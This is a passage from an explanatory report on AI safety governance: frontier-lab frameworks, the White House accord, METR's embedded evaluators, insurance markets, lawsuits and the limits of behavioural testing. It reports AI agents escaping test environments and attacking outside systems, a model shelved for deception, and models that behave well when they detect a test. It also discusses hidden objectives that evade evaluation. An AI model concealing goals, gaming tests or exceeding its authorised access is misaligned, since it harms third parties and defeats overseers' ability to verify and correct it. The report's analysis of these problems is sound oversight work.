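Voluntary reporting can be systematic. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous ability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets a High and a Critical threshold for each. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. Critical covers abilities that open unprecedented routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

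Suppose the invented company put a new model through the same process:

1. Staff run automated tests of the model's hacking ability. If the scores suggest that it may have reached High, specialists investigate further, perhaps by watching it attack a realistic practice network.
2. They put the results in a capabilities report. An internal safety advisory group reads it and judges whether the model has crossed the threshold.
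3. If it has, staff write a safeguards report, which explains how someone could turn the ability into harm, what stands in the way, and how well those safeguards work.
4. The advisory group recommends releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening the safeguards. Company leaders make the decision, which a committee of the board can review and the board can reverse.
5. The company publishes a system card with the tests, the reasons for release and, for a High model, information about its safeguards. It may summarise or redact sensitive parts.

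The 3,000 prohibited requests from the register belong in step 3. They test whether the assistant refuses to help, not whether it could help if someone got past its training and the filter. A model might refuse every request and still have capabilities well above the High threshold, so a register that recorded only the refusals would leave out the capabilities that make those refusals important.

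Most of this record stays inside the company. The system card usually includes the conclusion and some of the evidence, but not the draft in which a member of the advisory group objected. Readers may therefore be unable to tell how close the decision was, even if they trust everything in the card.

Version 3 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) uses a similar process under different names. It defines "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests to give the company time to respond before a model reaches one. When a model reaches such a level, Google writes a safety case, which an internal governance body reviews before release. Anthropic's policy adds a periodic risk report, which isn't tied to a launch and so can cover dangers that emerge months after the system card is published.

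The companies can change all these procedures without a regulator's permission, although California's disclosure rule applies to material changes. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic's board approves changes to its policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors.

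### A launch that OpenAI called off

A framework of this kind is of little use if it never delays a product. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

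OpenAI gave up the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which is good evidence that internal tests can change an expensive decision. Its competitors release new models every few weeks, and no American statute required the model to reach a particular alignment score. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI also says that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

It is harder to judge how voluntary the decision was. The government had already delayed one OpenAI launch that summer, and September was a terrible month for the company's reputation. The day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu (2026) recounts in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The two stories are compatible, since a company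 may ignore its own warnings when doing so has few consequences and act on them once the public is watching. If so, the shelving is evidence that voluntary standards can work under heavy public pressure, but it doesn't tell us much about what OpenAI would do under less pressure.

### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.) The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should establish four layers of control:

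- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor.

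The companies also promised to keep their models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. Anthropic had recently reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. The public learned of these incidents through voluntary disclosure. California's law would probably not have required reports of most of them, because it counts a loss of control only when someone is hurt.

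The accord had no deadlines for its first two months. The White House published them after a December 3 meeting between the companies and the administration's AI task force, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
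| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is keeping to the accord |

Oddly, a company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the minimum standards that the auditor might check. The commitment to a board review is weaker, since companies only "will aim to" hold one, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Their reports go to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires the reports to be published, so a company could keep every promise in the accord without customers or regulators learning anything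 about what its auditor found.

The accord also sets no penalties for a company that misses a deadline, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. He was also considering a ten-person board to oversee the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), but he didn't say who might sit on it. According to the accord, its measures may one day become law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it and called it only "a start".

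It could still gain some force through the courts. If Kierans and colleagues are right about negligence, an injured person's lawyer could point out that six leading developers had agreed that frontier developers should have outside audits. That could weaken the defence of a signatory that had skipped them, and perhaps that of Microsoft or Amazon too. But no court has to accept the argument, and it would help only after somebody had been harmed.

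### METR's desks at Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangement with METR goes further than the accord. In September, Amodei promised that the company would give embedded outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees, and on October 15 Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to answer publicly for its decisions but can't publish all the relevant information, because some would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants outsiders to see that information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. The company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

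Six METR employees have workspace and equipment at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Sizov's *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that the team can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to the team as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks. These conversations may turn out to be as useful as the equipment, because staff may mention experiments that nobody wrote up, which a reviewer could not learn about from a finished risk report.

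METR decides what to publish about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto publication. Anthropic may require redactions in narrow categories that the parties set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may describe the redactions in public and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

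In practice, redactions can be extensive. In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one in the October announcement, so the work may have run under separate terms. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

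The spring pilot had gone better, with METR stating in its report that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise. The November evidence was more sensitive, and Anthropic's reason is believable, since a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research would be useful to rivals. Still, outsiders had to take METR's judgement largely on trust, and much of the hidden evidence was open to several plausible interpretations. With the table of what was missing, readers could at least see where they could check METR's judgement and where they had to trust it.

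### A promise its author can rewrite

In the first version of its scaling policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up with their abilities. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped that promise as a unilateral commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what the company thinks the whole industry should do, and much of the stricter material is now in the recommendations for the industry. Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant, as Time reported in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (February 2026).

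When it announced the change, Anthropic said that tests had not produced the clear answers its original thresholds depended on, so a long time could pass in which nobody could show that a model was dangerous or that it was safe. It also said that governments had been slow to act, that the US government had come to care more about competitiveness, and that some of the security measures the policy might eventually have required were probably beyond any single company without government help. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to stop alone while competitors were racing ahead.

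These are serious reasons. If one careful developer stops and three less careful ones continue, the world may be no safer, and a company that has written an impossible standard into its policy should probably say so instead of pretending to meet it. But Anthropic could equally have made the argument about competitors in 2023, and any developer can make it at almost any time. People valued the promise to pause because it would hold when pausing was expensive. Anthropic withdrew it as an expensive pause was becoming more likely, and after that no customer, regulator or court could object that the company had broken it.

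Amendments can also make a policy stricter. In April 2026, version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy gave the company's independent governance body a larger role in outside reviews of its risk reports, according to the news site Signal and Syntax. A framework that nobody could revise would soon become outdated, as old statutes do. But the company chooses whether to tighten or loosen its framework, often with a competitor's launch or its own in mind.

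The same weakness affects the access arrangement. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic compares the embedded team to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, but a bank can't expel its examiners. METR could publicise an expulsion, which would badly embarrass a company that sells itself on safety. That threat is a real deterrent for Anthropic, but it would deter a company with a worse reputation less. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a requirement to fix what the testers find.

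A developer does not need a new law to make its promises harder to rewrite. It could announce any loosening 60 days before it takes effect, keep the old text in force until then, and apply the old rules to any model already in training. Outsiders would then have time to object before the change took effect. The developer could still amend the notice period itself, but only after giving 60 days' notice.

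## The case for leaving it to insurers, buyers and investors

A developer can loosen its own safety policy by posting a new version on its website, but it needs the other side's agreement to loosen a contract. Suppose the invented company from the register example sells its assistant to a group of hospitals and promises in the contract that the assistant complies with fewer than 1 in 1,000 prohibited cyberattack requests. If the promise is false, the hospitals can cancel, sue or demand their money back.

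The case for market pressure is that people who would lose money from a false safety claim have their own reason to check it. An insurer that might owe $100 million after an accident will want to see the test logs, and it can demand better tests each time the policy is renewed, typically once a year. Competing testing firms may also improve faster than a single regulator, which could use outdated tests for years without losing any business. If attackers start splitting each attack across twenty requests and a firm still tests only single requests, the insurers that rely on it will lose money, and some will switch to a firm that tests whole conversations.

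*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) argues that governments are badly placed to take the financial risks of inventing new testing methods, whereas private investors can back several methods at once and see which ones work. It also describes a Chinese technical standard under which a model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse. Developers know exactly what they have to achieve, but a model that answered one such question in twenty would pass, with a failure rate fifty times the one in the hospitals' contract.

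Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, use a formula that shows what uncertainty costs a buyer or investor:

$$RAV = E(X) - \lambda\,\sigma(X)$$

RAV is the risk-adjusted value of a purchase or investment. $E(X)$ is the buyer's expected return, $\sigma(X)$ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the return could vary, and $\lambda$ is how strongly the buyer dislikes uncertainty. Suppose the hospitals expect the assistant to save them $2 million a year, with a standard deviation of $5 million because a serious failure would be so expensive. If their $\lambda$ is 0.3, the assistant is worth $0.5 million a year to them. An audit that cut the standard deviation to $2 million would raise that value to $1.4 million, so the hospitals should be willing to pay up to $0.9 million a year for it.

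But Tomei and colleagues observe that $\lambda$ is low when people are excited about AI. If the hospitals' $\lambda$ dropped to 0.05, the same audit would be worth only $0.15 million to them, even though the assistant would be just as dangerous.

### What an insurer, a buyer and an investor want to see

An insurer usually starts with a questionnaire. For the hospital assistant, it would ask for much of what the claims register contains, plus a list of past incidents. The answers help it set the premium and the exclusions (losses the policy doesn't cover). An insurer can often refuse to pay if a customer lied about something important on the application, so a false answer may leave the company without cover after a loss. Tomei and colleagues point to commercial property as a precedent. When premiums rose in disaster-prone areas, owners replaced roofs and made other improvements to negotiate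 better rates.

A buyer can write the safety claim into the contract, along with a right to inspect logs and a duty to give notice before the model changes. It can also ask for an indemnity, a promise to cover the buyer's losses. A developer's willingness to give one is useful evidence, because an indemnity costs more to a developer that expects its product to fail. According to Tomei and colleagues, AI providers have offered unlimited indemnities to maintain sales.

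A small clinic can't negotiate terms like these and may have to rely on a certificate. For example, an outside body can certify that the way a company manages AI meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard. That certificate covers the company's procedures, so the clinic can learn little from it about how often a particular model helps an attacker.

Investors examine a company before putting money in, a process called due diligence. A large private investor can ask for unpublished test results, incident records and details of pending lawsuits, while someone who buys a few shares on the stock market mostly has to rely on what the company files with the securities regulator.

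### Insurers are writing AI out of ordinary policies

Until recently, most policies didn't mention AI, so a cyber policy might cover a data breach involving an AI system because nobody had excluded it. The law firm Fenwick reports that insurers are now adding explicit AI terms, more often to exclude it than to cover it. The most influential wording comes from Verisk, a company that writes standard insurance policy forms. Its form CG 40 47, dated January 2026, lets an insurer exclude generative AI from a commercial general liability policy, which covers a business when it injures people or damages property. The definition in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* includes any model that learns from data and can create content or responses. By July, more insurers were applying to state regulators to use this form and two related ones, according to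 Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

Some exclusions go further. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes one that removes cover for any claim "in any way involving" the customer's use of generative AI, even if that use is only alleged. Read literally, it could deny an architect cover for a faulty design because a colleague had used a chatbot to summarise the client's emails.

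These exclusions suggest that insurers aren't yet confident they can price AI risk. They also do little to encourage safety, because a company with 3,000 clean tests is denied cover for AI accidents just as a company with none is. Other policies may still pay. For example, directors' and officers' insurance may cover securities claims against a company that overstated what its AI could do (Jones Day, 2026). An insurer that sells such a policy has a direct interest in whether the company's public statements are true.

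Dedicated AI insurance gives careful companies more to gain. In 2025, the Canadian firm Armilla began selling cover, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup, combines insurance with audits against AIUC-1, its own standard for AI agents. If it certifies unsafe agents, the insurers behind it should end up paying for the resulting losses, so it has more reason to be strict than a certifier that only collects fees.

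### Three developers and one premium

Suppose three developers each want insurance against a $100 million loss. Their yearly chances of causing one are 1%, 3% and 5%, and each developer knows its own figure. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, a fair yearly premium is the chance multiplied by the loss. If no developer discloses its risk, the insurer charges each of them the average fair premium, $3 million. Now suppose a developer can prove its figure by paying $1.5 million a year for verification.

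| Yearly chance of loss | Fair premium | Fair premium plus verification | Premium if it stays silent | Does it verify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 million | $2.5 million | $3 million | Yes |
| 3% | $3 million | $4.5 million | $4 million, once the safest has verified | No |
| 5% | $5 million | $6.5 million | $4 million, once the safest has verified | No |

The safest developer verifies because its total cost is then $2.5 million instead of $3 million. The insurer then knows that the other two are riskier and charges each of them their average, $4 million. The middle developer still doesn't verify, because that would bring its total to $4.5 million, so it pays the same premium as the riskiest.

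If verification cost less than $1 million, the middle developer would verify too, and the insurer could work out that the one remaining unverified developer was the riskiest. If it cost more than $2 million, even the safest developer wouldn't verify. At today's price, an insurer could get the middle developer to verify by treating every unverified developer as the riskiest and charging it $5 million. But a competing insurer could offer the middle and riskiest developers cover for $4.2 million each, win their business and still make a profit on average, so competition among insurers can discourage disclosure.

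Verification also gives developers a financial reason to reduce risk. If the middle developer cut its risk to 1% and proved it, its yearly cost would fall from $4 million to $2.5 million, so it could spend up to $1.5 million a year on the improvement without losing money. If it couldn't prove the improvement, its premium wouldn't change.

Finally, suppose that disclosure is free and nobody can check it. All three developers say 1%, so the insurer learns nothing and charges each of them $3 million again.

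### When the government licenses the checkers

In a pure market, insurers and customers decide whether to demand a check and what it should cover. Hadfield and Clark propose a regulatory market, in which the government decides what result the public is entitled to, licenses private companies to test for it, and requires developers to hire one of them. Developers can compare the licensed companies on cost and efficiency, and can switch between them. They aren't supposed to be able to shop for a lower standard, because every licensed company has to achieve the result that the government set. (Clark works at Anthropic, which would be one of the customers.)

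Their main example concerns AI models that could help terrorists make biological weapons:

1. The government announces when it will start licensing testing companies, and a date by which every frontier developer must have a paid contract with one.
2. It appoints an expert group to judge the applicants. To get a licence, a company must show that its tests justify high confidence that a model won't help non-state attackers make listed toxins, even if they use the best known ways around its safeguards.
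3. The experts decide what counts as "high confidence" and issue the first licences.
4. Developers choose among the licensed companies, which run the tests.
5. The experts keep re-examining the testers' methods and results, add more specific measures as knowledge improves, and can suspend or withdraw a licence.

Officials might then have to supervise five or ten testing companies instead of a thousand AI companies, and each tester would have a reason to report a rival that cheated. Officials would still need enough expertise and money to supervise well. Hadfield and Clark cite two failures of oversight. Credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis had no formal government oversight and were largely safe from lawsuits over their errors. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own work and had too little funding to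 check it. In a regulatory market, developers would also be paying their testers, which creates a conflict of interest.

Competition between testers also requires enough customers. Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three developers may be too few to support several testers. Their proposal therefore looks better suited to hospital chatbots, which thousands of organisations might use, than to frontier models, which only a few companies build.

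In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman describe a version that relies more on rewards. Under a recent Ohio bill, if someone sued a developer that had submitted to a licensed "independent verification organisation", the court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Insurers could charge verified developers less, and governments and companies could refuse to buy from unverified ones. Freedman runs Fathom, which published the essay.

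The reward could backfire if verifiers can get licences too easily. A verified developer's premium might fall because its victims lose more cases, even if it causes no fewer accidents. The proposal would let the state revoke a verifier's licence for misleading the state, losing its independence or using obsolete methods, but officials would first have to detect the problem.

### Making false claims expensive

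In the example where all three developers say 1%, the market fails because lying carries no penalty. A developer that convinced the insurer would pay $1 million instead of $3 million, saving $2 million. If one lie in five is discovered, the penalty has to exceed $10 million to make lying unprofitable on average. SB 53's maximum penalty for false statements, $1 million per violation, is well below that, but older laws against deceiving consumers and investors also apply to AI companies.

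On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI under state consumer-protection laws. According to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves. Arizona alleges that it encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. Florida had already sued in June. It is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land, and a court order to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to the privacy group EPIC.

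According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied to the eight states that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, that no system can be perfect, and that it would keep adding safeguards. It asked for policies that cover the whole industry. It also said teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, though an average is weak evidence about the few who may be in danger.

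These suits could make companies more careful about what they claim, but they could also make the claims vaguer. With enough tests, a promise of fewer than 1 in 1,000 failures is much easier to disprove than a claim to be "industry-leading", and American courts often treat vague boasts as sales talk that nobody should rely on. A company's lawyers may therefore prefer vague claims, even though these are the least useful to an insurer.

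California's November suit concerns more specific assurances. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI told the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. The complaint alleges that in July, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI, for about two and a half days. OpenAI allegedly found out only when Hugging Face told it days later. According to the complaint, OpenAI has since acknowledged to the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

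A court has not yet decided whether OpenAI's assurances were misleading. If the allegations are right, an insurer with access to the monitoring records could have caught the problem before July. Hugging Face couldn't have demanded those records, because it was a bystander to OpenAI's tests, not a customer negotiating a contract. California is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and nuisance law exists partly to deal with harm to the public.

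### Ninety-three pages of risk factors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a document, usually called an S-1, that describes the business and its risks. Investors can sue if important statements in it were false or misleading. CBS News reports that Anthropic's filing, which became public in October 2026, has 93 pages of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology.

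The warning contains less information than it seems to, though it is remarkable for a company to give it to prospective shareholders. A company's lawyers would want it in the filing whether they thought the chance of catastrophe was one in ten or one in a million, because leaving out a risk can lead to a lawsuit and including one rarely does. Evidence that is about equally likely whether the risk is high or low scores close to zero on the measure that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss. An investor would learn more from the number of times a model had escaped from a test, with dates.

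In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) argues that it plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also reads it as putting AI that improves AI at the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, investors have a financial reason to want the company to quickly develop one of the things that safety researchers worry about most.

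Anthropic's IPO filing is also written for investors, and it covers other people's interests only when they affect the share price. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that it contains little about the risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second prospectus for those people.

### Strangers, catastrophes and thin records

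A premium covers only the losses that someone can make the developer pay for. Suppose the $100 million accident also does $900 million of damage to strangers who can't sue. Cutting the accident's yearly chance from 3% to 1% would then save society $20 million a year on average, but would save the developer only $2 million in premiums. If the safety measure cost $5 million, the developer would have no financial reason to adopt it. The $E(X)$ term in Tomei and colleagues' formula has the same gap, since it counts the buyer's own returns and leaves out harm to others unless someone adds it. Tomei and colleagues don't claim that markets alone can protect society.

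Defenders of the market can reply that liability law makes it account for harm to strangers. If the strangers could sue, the insurer would have to cover their $900 million in losses, and the premium would reflect that. This works best when victims can tell who harmed them, but a hospital whose network goes down in an attack may never find out which chatbot the attacker used.

Very large losses are harder to deal with. If a policy pays at most $100 million, the insurer has no financial reason to care whether an accident costs $200 million or $200 billion, and a developer can't pay more than it owns. AI accidents may also happen to many customers at once. If 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss, and their failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $10 million in total. If all the hospitals use the same model and it fails everywhere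 on the same day, the average is still $10 million a year, but it comes as a single $1 billion bill about once a century.

Tomei and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds as a backstop. Investors put up money in advance, earn interest, and lose some or all of their principal if a specified disaster happens. This spreads the loss well beyond the insurance industry. But the bond's trigger may not match the actual damage, and even a large bond market couldn't compensate anyone for the kind of catastrophe Anthropic mentions in its filing.

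Insurers also have few past accidents to learn from. The developers in the example knew their own risks exactly, but real developers and their insurers would not. A developer with a 1% yearly risk of a loss has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one, and a developer with a 5% risk has about a 60% chance. Ten years without a loss is therefore weak evidence that a developer is the safer kind, and by then it would have replaced its models many times.

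Tomei and colleagues answer with the example of cyber insurance. That market is still young, but they say it has improved the analysis of cyber risk and encouraged better security, because insurers charge more to companies with weak defences or refuse to cover them. An insurer can require sensible precautions before it has enough accident data to calculate an exact premium. For AI, it could require logs, outside testing and a limit on what an agent can do without approval, though it would rely more on its engineers' judgement than on accident statistics.

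All of this depends on knowing who must pay after an accident. Hadfield and Freedman argue that insurers can't price AI risk without clear liability rules, which only governments can supply. They still see a role for private checking. The body that regulates thousands of American brokerage firms, for instance, is a private organisation under government supervision. They also note that much of the liability law already exists, since companies have a general duty to take reasonable care and people are suing AI developers over chatbots' role in self-harm. Until courts decide more of those cases, an insurer can't know whether a $100 million accident would cost its customer $100 million or nothing. For the developer with a 3% risk, the fair premium could be anywhere from zero to $3 million.

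## The case that today's evidence cannot support the strongest claims

Suppose the courts settle who pays for AI accidents, and an insurer also asks the invented company for assurance that its assistant has no hidden objective, meaning an aim that a model pursues while concealing it from its developer. The company runs 3,000 more tests and reports that it found nothing suspicious. A regulator or the company's own board would have received the same results, so it doesn't matter much who asks for the assurance if the tests can't show that the objective is absent.

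Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests can't verify the strongest safety claims. A model that hides an objective during tests can leave the same record as a model without one, so passing the tests doesn't show that a model has no hidden objective. They extend the argument to claims that a model shows no early signs of escaping control and that its most dangerous abilities stay below some limit. They don't accuse developers of fraud, and they accept that ordinary tests work well for many smaller claims.

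### One clean record, two explanations

How far a clean record should reassure anyone depends on how well a model could hide. Let $h$ be the probability, before any tests, that the model has a hidden objective. Let $s$ be the probability that a model with a hidden objective would pass every test anyway, and assume that a model without one always passes. After a clean set of tests, the probability of a hidden objective is

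$$\frac{hs}{hs + (1 - h)}$$

Suppose $h$ is 5%. If a model with a hidden objective had only a 10% chance of passing, a clean record would lower the probability of a hidden objective to about 0.5%. If such a model were certain to pass, the probability would stay at 5%, and the evidence would score zero on the measure that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss. More tests help find ordinary faults, because each test is another chance for a fault to appear, but they don't help with a model that recognises tests and behaves well in all of them.

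So the "cannot" in Seth and Sankarapu's title is right for a model that conceals perfectly but too strong for one that conceals clumsily. Only experiments can show which of these current models resemble. Behavioural testing did catch something in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and without the safeguards of Anthropic's general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

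Newer Claude models attacked less often when the institute replayed the scenario, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested. Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models should also behave better in real use if the cause was training, but they may not if it was awareness of the test.

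### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the structure of the evidence doesn't support inferring the claim from it. Assurance that rests on such a claim is fragile assurance. A fragile claim may still be true. The invented company's assistant may well have no hidden objective, but 3,000 tests that found no problem are the wrong kind of evidence for that claim, even if an auditor repeats them all.

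The audit gap is the difference between the access a rule assumes outside checkers have and the access they actually have. Seth and Sankarapu place both levels of access on a five-level scale.

| Level of access | What the checker can do |
|---|---|
| Behavioural | Send the model requests and read its replies |
| Outside-the-box | Also read documents, such as system cards and descriptions of the training data |
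| Grey-box | Examine some of the model's internal activity, usually under contract or on a secure machine |
| White-box | Examine all the weights, the training data and the training process |
| State-embedded | Check as a government body, with legal powers of access |

For each law or policy, $A$ is the level that its accepted evidence implicitly assumes, and $V$ is the highest level that evaluators such as METR and the UK institute could routinely get under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. The grade is Green if $V$ is at least as high as $A$, Amber if $V$ is lower but a controlled access arrangement could close the gap, and Red if closing the gap would take access or tools that checkers don't yet have at scale.

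Seth and Sankarapu graded 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks this way and rated 16 of them Amber. The three Reds were the EU's rules for high-risk systems, California's SB 53, and SB 1047, the stricter Californian bill that preceded SB 53 and was vetoed. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit with a questionnaire, got a split Green and Amber grade because it mostly covers properties that tests can measure, such as bias and robustness to specified inputs. A UN resolution got no grade.

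These grades rest heavily on judgement, as Seth and Sankarapu partly acknowledge. They checked only four of the 21 against the legal text and used secondary sources for the others. One of the four was SB 53, which they wrongly say has no civil penalties. The colours don't follow from the definitions either. Eight of the Amber entries presume only behavioural access, which evaluators already have, so by the formula they should be Green. SB 53 and the EU's rules for models with systemic risk presume the same access, yet one is Red and the other Amber.

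The grades depend mainly on how Seth and Sankarapu read what each text implicitly requires developers to show. They take SB 53's required summary of catastrophic risk assessments to presume that the developer can establish the absence of hidden objectives. A Californian legislator could reasonably answer that the law requires only an honest account of the assessment. Seth and Sankarapu concede that many regulators may have deliberately settled for a documented process. They also tried moving five debatable Ambers to Green for narrower claims and found that 17 of the 21 would still have a gap, but this check doesn't test their reading of the laws.

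The argument about hidden objectives doesn't depend on the table, or on whether any government has passed a law about AI.

### METR's October review

Reviewers can agree with a strong claim and still think the evidence for it is poor. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) came to roughly that view of Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They wrote the review for METR and call it "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, and it redacted nothing.

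Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

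Limited ability is a good reason to think a model is safe, but that reason weakens as models become more capable. Anthropic's case also depends on limited ability more than it may seem to. The first numbered claim in its chapter is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, broadly the skills a model would need to act against its developer unnoticed. If that claim is wrong, $s$ goes up and the company's alignment tests also become weaker evidence. The chapter lists stronger covert capabilities as a limitation, along with the chance that abilities change suddenly as models get bigger.

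According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development.

Cotra (2026), who works on METR's investigations but was writing for herself, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of verification is premature because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. For example, a good score on an alignment benchmark could mean that a model is better behaved or that its training taught it to game the benchmark, and it is hard to tell which. If she is right, nobody yet knows how to write the certificate the insurer has asked for. She would rather see outside investigators form hypotheses,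 look for evidence in many ways, and publish enough of it for readers to reach their own conclusions.

### Hazards come before tests

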